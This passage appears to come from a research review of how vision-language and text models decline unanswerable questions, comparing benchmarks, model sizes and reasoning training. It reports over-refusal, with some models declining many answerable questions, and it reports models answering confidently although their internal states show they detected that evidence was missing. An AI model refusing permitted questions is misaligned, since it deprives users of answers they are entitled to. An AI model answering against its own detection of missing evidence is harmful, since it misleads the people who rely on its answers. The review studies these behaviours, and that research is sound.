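Zhu, Duan and colleagues tested 28 models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to classify each response as a refusal or not, counting indirect refusals such as a remark that the question is philosophical. The conference version of the paper reports that people agreed with these classifications 91.43% of the time and with one another 95.24% of the time. The average refusal rate was 21.3%.

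They then fitted a straight line relating refusal rate to parameter count for the 25 models not made by OpenAI. The correlation was 0.46 (R² = 0.21), so the line accounts for 21% of the variation in refusal rates. Predicting a model's refusal rate from its size would give a typical error only about 11% smaller than predicting the average every time. The models with the highest and lowest refusal rates were similar in size: Meta's Llama-3.2-90B-Vision refused 55.3% of the questions, and Alibaba's QVQ-72B, an experimental reasoning model, refused 7.4%. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, with only 4.2 billion parameters, refused 30.03%.

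Size can have a substantial effect on refusal even when R² is low, because pooling model families mixes the effect of size with the effect of training. Suppose one developer's 2B and 8B models refuse 20% and 30% of unanswerable questions, while another's 30B and 70B models refuse 10% and 20%. In each family, the larger model refuses 10 percentage points more often. Yet across all four models, the correlation between size and refusal is −0.29, because the second developer trained its models to answer more readily. Conversely, if the developers of the largest models happen to train them to refuse, size will seem to matter even if it has no effect.

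The correlation of 0.46 is also uncertain. If the 25 models were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.72, but 14 of them belong to one family, InternVL2.5, in seven sizes with two versions of each. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision also contributes more to the correlation than any other model, because it is both the largest and the furthest from the average refusal rate.

### Effects of how MoHoBench chose its questions

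Before the test, Zhu, Duan and colleagues gave every candidate question to five strong models (o1, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and QVQ-72B) and kept only the questions that at least three of them tried to answer. They later tested the same five models. Because at most two of the five could have refused any question that was kept, their average refusal rate on those questions was at most 40% in the filtering round, regardless of how many discarded questions they had refused.

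The possible bias is large. If five models each refuse a random half of the candidate questions, they will have refused only 31% of those that survive the filter. A sixth model that also refuses a random half, but wasn't used in the filtering, will still refuse 50%. The real bias is probably smaller, because models tend to find the same questions hard, and some of it would disappear if the five models generated new answers for the final test. But three of the five models above 70 billion parameters in the regression had helped filter the questions, so the filter probably lowered the largest models' scores more than the smaller models' scores. The correlation on unfiltered questions could therefore be higher than 0.46.

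The lack of answerable questions is a more serious problem, because a refusal rate can be misleading without them. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a test built on illogical images, an open LLaVA model correctly labelled 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, more than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini Flash. But it also labelled almost all of the ordinary, answerable questions as unanswerable, despite an instruction to use that label only when appropriate. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision might have a milder form of the same tendency. It had MoHoBench's highest refusal rate but the lowest score for the reasons it gave, as one would expect from a low refusal threshold.

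Refusal also depended on the question category. The models mostly refused context-dependent and false-premise questions, and vague ones less often. Most models refused fewer than 5% of the subjective questions, but Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision, the two with the highest refusal rates overall, each refused more than 30%. Since subjective questions make up a third of the benchmark, they account for at least 10 of Phi-3.5-Vision's 30 points, and less than 2 points for most other models.

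It is debatable whether a model should refuse such questions at all. A person asked whether a scene expresses loneliness might reasonably offer an interpretation. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people decline different kinds of question. People declined 75% of the questions that depended on personal taste, but between 89% and 99% of the other kinds that called for refusal. Some of the differences between models on MoHoBench may therefore reflect how developers trained them to handle matters of opinion, and have little to do with perception or size.

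### Four sizes of Qwen3-VL

Zhu, Duan and colleagues also report results for two sizes of InternVL2.5 on a separate set of 1,320 unanswerable questions. The 2B model refused 14.3% of them and the 8B model 13.1%, a difference well within sampling error, although the 8B model scored 11 points higher on MMMU. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 28.9% of the same questions. In this comparison, switching families at nearly the same size changed the refusal rate much more than quadrupling the size within a family.

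Wu and colleagues provide better evidence, because their benchmark, AbstainEQA, measures both kinds of error. In it, a household robot answers questions using video of the rooms it has passed through. For instance, the robot should decline to say whether the bathroom floor is wet if it has never been in the bathroom. The annotators rewrote 1,636 answerable questions from an existing benchmark to call for refusal, and the models had to handle both versions.

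Wu and colleagues report recall, which is the refusal rate on the unanswerable questions, and precision, the share of a model's refusals that were warranted. As there are equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the over-refusal rate follows from these:

ORR = RR · (1 − precision) / precision

The resulting error rates reproduce the overall accuracy Wu and colleagues report for each model. The table adds d′, the measure of discrimination, for the two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (2025). The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version reasons at length first.

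| Qwen3-VL model | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B Instruct | 23.6% | 11.9% | 0.46 |
| 4B Instruct | 27.9% | 6.7% | 0.92 |
| 8B Instruct | 33.9% | 7.5% | 1.03 |
| 32B Instruct | 31.3% | 4.5% | 1.21 |
| 2B Thinking | 25.6% | 8.6% | 0.71 |
| 4B Thinking | 27.1% | 6.1% | 0.94 |
| 8B Thinking | 27.0% | 5.3% | 1.01 |
| 32B Thinking | 21.7% | 2.0% | 1.28 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that abstention improves with size within the Qwen families. The refusal rates only partly support this, since the 32B model refuses unanswerable questions less often than the 8B in both versions. But discrimination (d′), which measures how well a model separates answerable from unanswerable questions, rises with each increase in size. Among the four Thinking models, the 32B has the highest d′ because it so rarely refuses answerable questions. It also has a higher refusal threshold than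 the smaller models and refuses the fewest unanswerable questions, so a benchmark made up only of unanswerable questions would have ranked it last.

Among the Instruct models, the largest gain in d′ is from 2B to 4B. The gain of 0.18 from 8B to 32B barely exceeds the margin of error, which is about 0.17 if the results are independent. Among the Thinking models, the largest gain is 0.27, from 8B to 32B, with a margin of error of about 0.20. All four sizes are dense, so the ambiguity between total and active parameters that affected the 30B model in MMOOC doesn't arise.

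A larger model might do better because it understands the questions better, rather than because it perceives more in the video. The rewritten questions differ from the originals in wording as well as in answerability, and words such as "who" appear far more often in one set than in the other. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word frequencies alone, and it sorted 85.9% of the questions correctly without any video. The best Qwen3-VL model reached 63.4%, though the Qwen models had no such training.

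This pattern does not hold across developers. In the main comparison, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-4B declined 27.3% of the unanswerable questions, more than OpenAI's GPT-5 (22.2%) or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%). Both are almost certainly much larger, although their sizes are not public. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models tested, at 42.8%, compared with 91.2% for humans.

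### Asking for a better view

When a model lacks the evidence to answer, asking the user for help can sometimes be more useful than refusing. If a box hides an object, for example, the model could ask the user to move the box. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models would ask for this kind of help in seven situations, including hidden objects, blurred images and unfinished sketches. In the main test, a model chooses from a list of four possible answers, one or more suggestions such as moving the obstacle, and an option to abstain. If it chooses a valid suggestion, it sees a new image and chooses again. Abstaining ends the trial and counts as a failure.

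Models averaged 17.5% accuracy on this test, where they had to ask for help, compared with 79.8% when the objects were clearly visible, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. Accuracy did not rise with model size. InternVL3-1B scored 27.1% and InternVL3-8B scored 12.7%. In the LLaVA-OneVision family, the 0.5B model scored 24.8%, the 7B 12.4% and the 72B 13.0%. Qwen2.5-VL's 3B, 7B and 32B models all scored about 10% to 11%.

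The smallest models did better without identifying what was missing. Choosing among the four answers at random would score 25%, about the same as InternVL3-1B and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision. De Min and colleagues also replaced the useful suggestions with nonsensical ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. The models that had seemed most likely to ask for help chose these just as often. The Decoder reports that a 7B LLaVA-NeXT model chose the nonsensical suggestions 49% of the time and the useful ones 37% of the time.

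De Min and colleagues attribute the apparent helpfulness of such models to a lower rate of abstention. InternVL3-8B scored below InternVL3-1B partly because it more often declined questions it could not answer from the image. Declining was less helpful than asking for a better view but better than guessing, so the lower score does not by itself show that the 8B model is worse at refusing. This fits the higher refusal rates of mid-sized models on MMOOC's yes/no questions. However, ProactiveBench has no matched answerable questions, so it cannot show whether the 8B model also declines questions it could answer.

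Training made far more difference than size. De Min and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers and, to a lesser extent, useful suggestions. The models reached accuracies of 37.4% and 38.6%, higher than any of the 22 models in the original test.

### Ignoring distractions

A model that can ignore misleading material should more easily answer shifted in-context questions, such as the one about "this Picasso painting". Liu, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant images and text to school science questions and measured how far accuracy fell (*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, AAAI 2026).

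Adding an irrelevant or misleading hint generally reduced accuracy less in larger models. InternVL2's accuracy fell by 7.25 points at 1B, 9.05 at 2B, 1.20 at 8B and 2.40 at 26B, and LLaVA's fell by 5.90 points at 7B, 4.70 at 13B and 2.00 at 34B. But Qwen2-VL-7B lost slightly more than Qwen2-VL-2B in the same test, and LLaVA's losses grew with size when the distraction was in the middle of a useful hint. InternVL2 and LLaVA had also been trained on ScienceQA, the source of the questions, so they may have resisted distraction partly because they remembered the questions.

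Every question in the study has an answer, so refusal is never the right response. The results suggest that increasing model size could reduce errors on misleadingly framed but answerable questions, at least up to about 8B parameters in the InternVL2 family. They do not show that larger models are better at noticing when no answer exists. A model that answers despite irrelevant material might also answer when essential evidence is missing.

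### The wording of refusals

Models that refuse equally often may still word their refusals differently. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful text prompts to 16 models and recorded how often their refusals contained features such as apologies, moral criticism or offers of other help. The models included two text-only pairs that differ in size. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points across these features, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B differed by 8.7. The biggest difference between the Qwen models was in apologies, which appeared in 14% of the smaller model's refusals and 61% of the larger one's.

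Both Llama models also usually refused without giving a substantive reason (77% of refusals for the 8B model and 68% for the 70B), whereas most of the other models usually gave an ethical reason. Model family predicted whether a model would give a generic refusal better than size did.

An evaluator who counted refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would find far more in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B, even if the two refused equally often. Comparing model sizes by keyword could therefore make a change in wording look like a change in calibration. These findings come from harmful text requests, so the figures do not carry over directly to refusals about missing visual evidence.

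### Size within a family and across families

Among small models in the same family, larger ones are probably better at distinguishing questions they should answer from questions they should refuse. The strongest evidence is the Qwen3-VL results on AbstainEQA, where this ability keeps improving up to 32B. Evidence for gains above 8B comes mostly from that family. A higher refusal rate is not a reliable sign of improvement, because the larger models may make this distinction better while refusing less.

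Studies of text-only models conflict on whether the gains continue at much larger sizes. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that size had almost no effect on average abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tend to abstain better, and that Qwen3 models generally outperform the others. These models don't process images, so neither result tests whether larger multimodal models refuse better because they see better.

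Parameter count is a poor guide to refusal across model families. MoHoBench's weak correlation is compatible with a real effect of size, but a buyer could not rely on it to choose between models from different developers. Phi-3.5-Vision refused four times as often as a model 17 times its size, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused twice as often as an InternVL2.5 model of nearly the same size. Differences in training are the most likely explanation, although none of these comparisons separates the effects of training from those of architecture.

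## Does a more capable model refuse better?

Benchmark scores measure how well a model reads images, so they might predict refusal across developers better than parameter counts do. But a model can also raise its score by guessing more often.

### What a benchmark rewards

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) point out in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that most evaluations of multimodal models assume every question has an answer. Suppose a question about the pharmacy photograph offers four prices for a bottle whose label the model cannot read. If a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns none, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, or 0.5 if the model can rule out two of the prices. Declining earns zero, so it never scores higher than guessing, however little the model knows.

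A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs p points and the model has a probability c of being right, then

expected score from answering = c − p(1 − c)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when c, the probability of being right, is greater than p / (1 + p), where p is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one third of a point, the cut-off is 25%, so a random guess among four options breaks even. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

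The penalty for wrong answers can also reverse a ranking. For example, one model might answer all 100 questions on a test and get 70 right, 10 of them by guessing, while another answers 64 correctly and declines the rest. Without a penalty, the first model wins by 70 points to 64. A penalty of one third of a point per wrong answer lowers its score to 60, and a penalty of one point lowers it to 40, so it loses in both cases.

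Even with a penalty for wrong answers, a test made up of answerable questions does not measure evidence-based refusal. It rewards a model for refusing when it cannot read a label that a model with better vision could read. The scoring rule affects a model's behaviour only if the developer uses such scores to train the model or choose between versions of it.

### Solvable and unsolvable versions of the same question

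An early test of the gap between answering and refusing came from Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2025. They took questions from MMBench, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and removed those that GPT-4 could answer without the image. They then made the remaining questions unsolvable in three ways:

- **Absent answer (820 questions).** They deleted the correct option. A question about the number of bottles on the shelf might offer four, five and eight, but not six.
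- **Incompatible answer set (919 questions).** They replaced all the options with those of another question, so the choices might be days of the week.
- **Incompatible image and question (356 questions).** They paired the question with an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a beach.

Under the main measure, *dual accuracy*, a model gets credit only if it answers the original question correctly and declines the unsolvable version, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero. It must also succeed with the options in every rotated order. On the first two tasks, a model can also succeed on the unsolvable version by giving the correct answer missing from the options.

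The table shows dual accuracy when the prompt contains no hint that a question might be unsolvable. The second column shows accuracy on the original questions for the absent-answer task, when the prompt includes an instruction to reply with an option's letter.

| Model | Original questions | Absent answer | Incompatible answers | Incompatible image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 67.0% | 22.2% | 17.8% | 9.6% |
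| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| InternVL2-2B | 78.2% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 15.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 87.7% | 28.5% | 30.1% | 28.4% |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7% | 32.2% | 46.1% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 52.4% | 60.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 45.6% | 56.1% | 65.2% |

Across all 22 models, accuracy on the original questions correlated only weakly with dual accuracy, at 0.15 to 0.27 depending on the task. With so few models, a correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.6, so these results do not rule out a moderate relationship.

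The correlation is weak partly because the sample mixes developers. The five closed models had ordinary scores on the original questions but did well on the unsolvable ones, which Miyai and colleagues attribute to refusal training. Among the 17 open models alone, the correlation on the absent-answer task is 0.42. Within the InternVL2 family, dual accuracy rises steadily with size and benchmark accuracy. It also rises sharply from Qwen2-VL-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which are nearly the same size but differ in many aspects of their training.

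LLaVA-OneVision is the clearest exception. Its 7B model answers far more of the original questions than its 0.5B model, but has much lower dual accuracy. The order reverses when the prompt tells the models to choose "None of the above" if every option is wrong, with the 7B model scoring 25.9% on the absent-answer task and the 0.5B model 0.1%. The smaller model's lead without this instruction is therefore poor evidence that it understood which questions were unsolvable.

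With such instructions, the correlation between original and dual accuracy rises to between 0.63 and 0.65, but some of this correlation is built in because dual accuracy includes the original question. For the unsolvable versions alone, the correlation is at most about 0.4 under any prompt. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that tests with an explicit "unanswerable" option measure prompted judgements of answerability, not whether a model declines unprompted.

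Miyai and colleagues also tested whether failures came from poor vision. They wrote the correct answer into the prompt, left it out of the options and added "None of the above". GPT-4o mostly chose "None of the above", so better vision would probably improve its refusals. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so better vision alone would do little for them.

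### Newer models on altered MMMU questions

That test used models from 2025 or earlier. Madhusudhan and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, using questions from MMMU's science, engineering and medicine subjects. They made about half of the 553 questions unanswerable, for example by masking the relevant part of an image or adding a contradiction.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 answered 68.3% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 4.9% of the unanswerable ones. The corresponding figures were 60.7% and 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 50.0% and 4.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. GPT-5 therefore outscored Qwen2.5-VL-32B by more than 18 points on answerable questions but by less than one point on unanswerable ones.

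When a second prompt warned of consequences for wrong answers, refusals of unanswerable questions rose to 37.2% for GPT-5, 41.7% for Claude and 18.2% for Qwen. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 6.5 points for GPT-5, 1.0 for Claude and 2.7 for Qwen. The two stronger models could evidently recognize many of the unanswerable questions, but rarely declined them without the warning. With only three models from three developers, the test cannot show that general capability caused the difference.

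### Missing and misleading documents

Many systems search for documents or images before answering a question, and the search can return the wrong ones. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis et al., ACL 2026) tests how models respond when this happens. Its benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, has 2,775 samples. Each pairs a question, usually about an image, with useful evidence and with distractors, which are related documents or images that do not contain the answer.

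The models received each question under four conditions: no evidence, only useful evidence, only distractors, or a mixture. The prompt told them to rely on the evidence provided and recommended declining if unsure. GPT-4o classified each response as correct, incorrect or declined, and agreed with human labels more than 92% of the time.

The same questions appear with useful evidence, when a model should answer, and with only distractors, when it should decline. The results therefore show both kinds of refusal error, and the rates of declining in the two conditions give d′, the measure of discrimination.

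| Model | Correct with useful evidence | Declined with useful evidence | Declined with distractors only | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 61.2% | 1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 88.3% | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 76.1% | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 42.6% | 47.1% | 83.8% | 1.06 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B | 65.3% | 8.9% | 46.2% | 1.25 |
| InternVL3-9B | 61.2% | 7.7% | 35.9% | 1.06 |
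| InternVL3-38B | 64.2% | 13.2% | 55.2% | 1.25 |
| Ovis2-16B | 64.4% | 4.2% | 24.2% | 1.03 |
| Ovis2-34B | 66.5% | 6.7% | 38.7% | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 13.7% | 0.54 |

The models differ much more in how readily they refuse than in how well they distinguish questions they have the evidence to answer from those they don't (d′). GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 have almost the same d′, but Claude refused nearly three times as often when it had the evidence it needed. The five closed models in the full results have a d′ between 1.24 and 1.40, while 11 of the 14 open models fall between 1.03 and 1.26. MiniCPM-V-4.5, with 8 billion parameters, distinguishes the two kinds of question about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.24).

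These comparisons are between different developers' models, except for the two InternVL3 models and the two Ovis2 models. In both pairs, the larger model's d′ is nearly 0.2 higher, compared with a margin of error of about 0.12. This agrees with the gains within model families on other benchmarks.

The results also show that the ranking of models can depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. Ovis2-34B beats Claude Opus 4 by 17 points on accuracy with useful evidence. But when Claude gave an answer, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 71% for Ovis2-34B. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, Claude would lead slightly, with 39.9 points per 100 questions to Ovis2-34B's 38.7.

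The choice of questions may have affected some of the scores. Moratelli and colleagues kept a question only if four screening models, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, had all answered it incorrectly without evidence. They excluded any question that one of the four declined. The four models' low rates of declining without evidence, between 1.4% and 7.1%, therefore partly result from this selection. It could also have lowered their refusal rates in the other conditions.

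When useful evidence and distractors appeared together, GPT-5's wrong answers rose from 12.6% to 25.5%, but its refusals rose only from 14.3% to 15.0%. Other models refused too often in some of these cases. When the useful evidence was an image and the distractors were text, Mistral-Small-3.1 refused 97.4% of the questions and answered only 1.1% correctly. The misleading text seems to have outweighed an image that contained the answer.

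### Answering and refusing in text-only models

Muhamed and colleagues compared answering and refusing across model sizes in three families of text-only models. They counted a refusal as accurate only if the model also identified the right defect in the documents.

In the Qwen 1.5 family, answer accuracy rose from 13.0% at 4B to 56.1% at 7B, while refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, refusal accuracy roughly tripled from 8B to 70B, while answer accuracy fell slightly. OLMo-2's refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% at 1B to 19.3% at 32B, although its answer accuracy peaked at 7B.

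Muhamed and colleagues conclude that the two abilities scale independently. Their results support this, but not the abstract's broader claim that scale does not improve refusal, because refusal accuracy rose with size in two of the three model families.

A model can also refuse questions it has the knowledge to answer. GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the answerable questions on this test, although all the frontier models had answered the original versions correctly.

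### Reasoning training

Most of the comparisons above, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on MMOOC, are between models that differ in much more than reasoning training. A better test is to compare a reasoning model with the model it was trained from.

There is reason to expect such training to harm refusal. If every training problem has an answer, training gives the model a direct incentive to guess, whether or not anyone looks at a benchmark.

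*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested text-only models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The first model in each pair is a version of the second with additional reasoning training. The reasoning models' refusal rates on unanswerable questions were 24% lower on average. They refused less often even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved their answers. They often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

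Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model through its post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization mostly improved refusal, except on questions that lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then reduced refusal. Letting s1.1 reason longer improved its answers, but its refusals stayed the same or got worse. Greater reasoning effort had mixed effects for o1.

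These experiments hold the base model fixed, so they are good evidence that reasoning training changed refusal, but weaker evidence that it made models worse at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on the refusal rate for unanswerable questions, which also falls when a model's threshold for refusing rises. They found the same trend in the F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of refusals that were warranted, but a higher threshold can lower F1 too.

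The Qwen3-VL results on AbstainEQA allow a similar comparison for multimodal models because they include both missed refusals and over-refusals. At 32B, the Thinking version declined about 31% fewer unanswerable questions than the Instruct version, but it made fewer than half as many over-refusals and had a slightly higher d′. At 4B and 8B, the two versions had almost the same d′. At 2B, the Thinking version was clearly better at telling answerable and unanswerable questions apart. Reasoning training seems to have raised the threshold for refusing in the 8B and 32B models without making them worse at this distinction, although the two versions' post-training may differ in other ways.

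Other experiments keep the trained model fixed and change only how much it reasons. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning on their text-only test, its refusal accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. On the altered MMMU questions, asking models to write out their reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting) had little effect on refusals under the ordinary prompt. When the prompt included the warning about wrong answers, chain-of-thought raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate from 41.7% to 47.6% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's from 18.2% to 17.4%.

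Miyai and colleagues found larger effects from chain-of-thought prompting, in both directions. It raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's dual accuracy on the absent-answer task from 4.5% to 37.9%. With mismatched images, it lowered GPT-4o's dual accuracy from 65.2% to 57.2% and InternVL2-8B's from 28.4% to 14.9%. Chain-of-thought prompting seems to help most when a model has the necessary information but fails to use it. LLaVA-OneVision failed in this way even when the prompt contained the answer.

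Reasoning has a more consistent effect on answering than on refusing. On *VisRes Bench* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, turning on thinking mode improved the accuracy of every multimodal model compared. In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), researchers covered essential parts of images with mosaics. Multimodal reasoning models then rechecked both the image and their own reasoning more often, but still showed little ability to decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* similarly found that text-only reasoning models often failed to say that a problem had no solution, even though their internal states indicated it.

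## Detecting that evidence is missing and saying so

When o3 was filtering MMOOC's questions, it probably classed as unanswerable many that it later answered anyway. To decline a question for lack of evidence, a model has to detect that the evidence is missing and say so. A model that confidently names the pharmacy customer's illness may have failed at either step. Better vision or broader knowledge could help a model detect missing evidence, but would not help one that already detects it and answers anyway.

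### Reading a signal from inside a model

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. Without changing the model, researchers choose the weights using questions they have already labelled answerable or unanswerable, then test the probe on new questions.

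A probe's success is often measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off, so it measures discrimination alone. If the scores for the two kinds of question form bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92.

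A high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain information that distinguishes the two sets of questions, but not that the model uses it. The probe learned from labelled examples which numbers matter, and the later layers may not rely on the same ones. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than answerability, such as darkness if the unanswerable photographs in a dataset happen to be darker. To find out whether a signal affects refusal, researchers have to alter it and see whether the responses change.

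### Direct questions about unedited photographs

*From Knowing to Abstaining* introduces VAD-R, a benchmark of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs. Half are unanswerable, mostly because the relevant detail is too small or hidden. Only about a tenth of the unanswerable ones ask about something absent from the scene. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers removed those whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, then checked the unanswerable candidates against the photographs and passed 926 of 4,066. A human expert reviewed 100 test questions and confirmed 93 of the annotations.

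The test set has 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. Eleven models received each question under two conditions. In direct answering, they saw only the photograph and the question. In explicit judgement, they had to judge whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, and reply yes or no. The table shows eight of the models, with d′ calculated from the explicit judgements.

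| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, direct answering | Unanswerable questions judged unanswerable | Answerable questions judged unanswerable | d′ of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 18.7% | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 23.2% | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7% | 49.7% | 23.8% | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% | 0.91 |
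| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% | 2.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% | 2.54 |

Every model declined fewer than a quarter of the unanswerable questions when answering directly, but most recognized the large majority of them when asked whether they could be answered. Some of these judgement scores may overstate the models' ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled nearly every unanswerable question correctly, but it also labelled most of the answerable ones unanswerable. Qwen3.6-27B had an advantage because questions stayed in the benchmark as unanswerable only if that model had agreed that they were.

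For the open models, a higher refusal threshold in direct answering is enough to explain the gap. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its d′ of 2.02 but raised its threshold until it declined only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions, it should wrongly decline about 0.2% of the answerable ones, or less than one in 150, and in fact it declined none. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined about 3% of the answerable questions, which is more than a threshold change alone would produce, but a few mislabelled questions could account for the excess.

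The gap also depends on what the question is about. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 67% of the unanswerable location questions but only 11% of the unanswerable counting questions. When asked directly whether questions were answerable, it recognized 78% of the unanswerable counting questions, so it had evidently detected the problem in many of the cases where it gave a number anyway.

Probes trained on the hidden state of Qwen2.5-VL just before the first word of its response could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. In both the 3B and 7B versions, they did so about equally well whether the model was about to answer the question or judge whether it was answerable. A direction in the hidden states that separated the two kinds of question during explicit judgement also separated them during direct answering, with an AUROC of 0.90 for the 3B model and 0.94 for the 7B. The hidden states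 therefore contain information about answerability even when the prompt doesn't ask about it.

### Training a model to act on the signal

*From Knowing to Abstaining* also describes a training method, Rep2Act, meant to connect this signal to the response. The model first writes A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then gives its reasoning and its answer or refusal. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the letter from the hidden states, and part of the objective penalizes responses that contradict the letter.

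After training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B attempted answerable questions and declined unanswerable ones in 86.3% of VAD-R cases, up from 56.7%. This measure counts any attempt at an answerable question as correct, even if the answer is wrong. The 7B model improved from 59.3% to 88.7%. The trained 3B model declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 13.3% of the answerable ones, up from none. Ordinary fine-tuning reached at most 77.7% on the combined measure. Scores on three general visual benchmarks changed by less than one point.

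A variant of the training tested whether a stronger internal signal would be enough. During direct answering, it moved the 3B model's hidden states along the judgement direction towards their values during explicit judgement. This improved decisions by only 0.7 points over similar training without it. Training the decision itself worked much better, which suggests that the main weakness was in how the model turned the signal into a response.

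However, the improvements carried over poorly to other benchmarks. Training raised the 3B model's share of right decisions from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench, which covers code, geometry, tables and photographs, and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA, whose unanswerable cases come from altered images and questions. Always answering would be the right decision for about half of the questions on either benchmark. The trained model's answerability score had an AUROC of 0.93 on VAD-R but only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.58 on UNK-VQA. The training may have taught the model to recognize when details are too small or hidden, but not when evidence is missing in general.

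### Physics videos with undeterminable outcomes

A signal that transfers between different kinds of missing evidence would be better evidence of detection. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, looked for one using 1,404 matched pairs made with a physics simulator. In each pair, one version of a question has a determinable answer and the other does not. The pairs fall into four sets:

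- **Occlusion (202 pairs).** A wall hides the outcome, such as where a rolling ball ends up.
- **Chaotic motion (500 pairs).** The video stops before an unpredictable outcome, such as which face of a tumbling die lands on top.
- **Ill-posed questions (202 and 500 pairs).** The video stays the same, but the question asks for a detail it doesn't show or about something that doesn't exist.

They tested 16 models with ordinary prompts, with a required output format, and with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote. The main score, with RR and ORR for the refusal and over-refusal rates as before, is

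PECS = accuracy on answerable questions × max(0, RR − ORR)

As with the balanced score, a model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with ordinary prompts, at 0.292. It answered 63% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 49% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5 declined between 9% and 12% of the unanswerable questions, depending on its reasoning setting, and the separate GPT-5 Pro model declined 18%.

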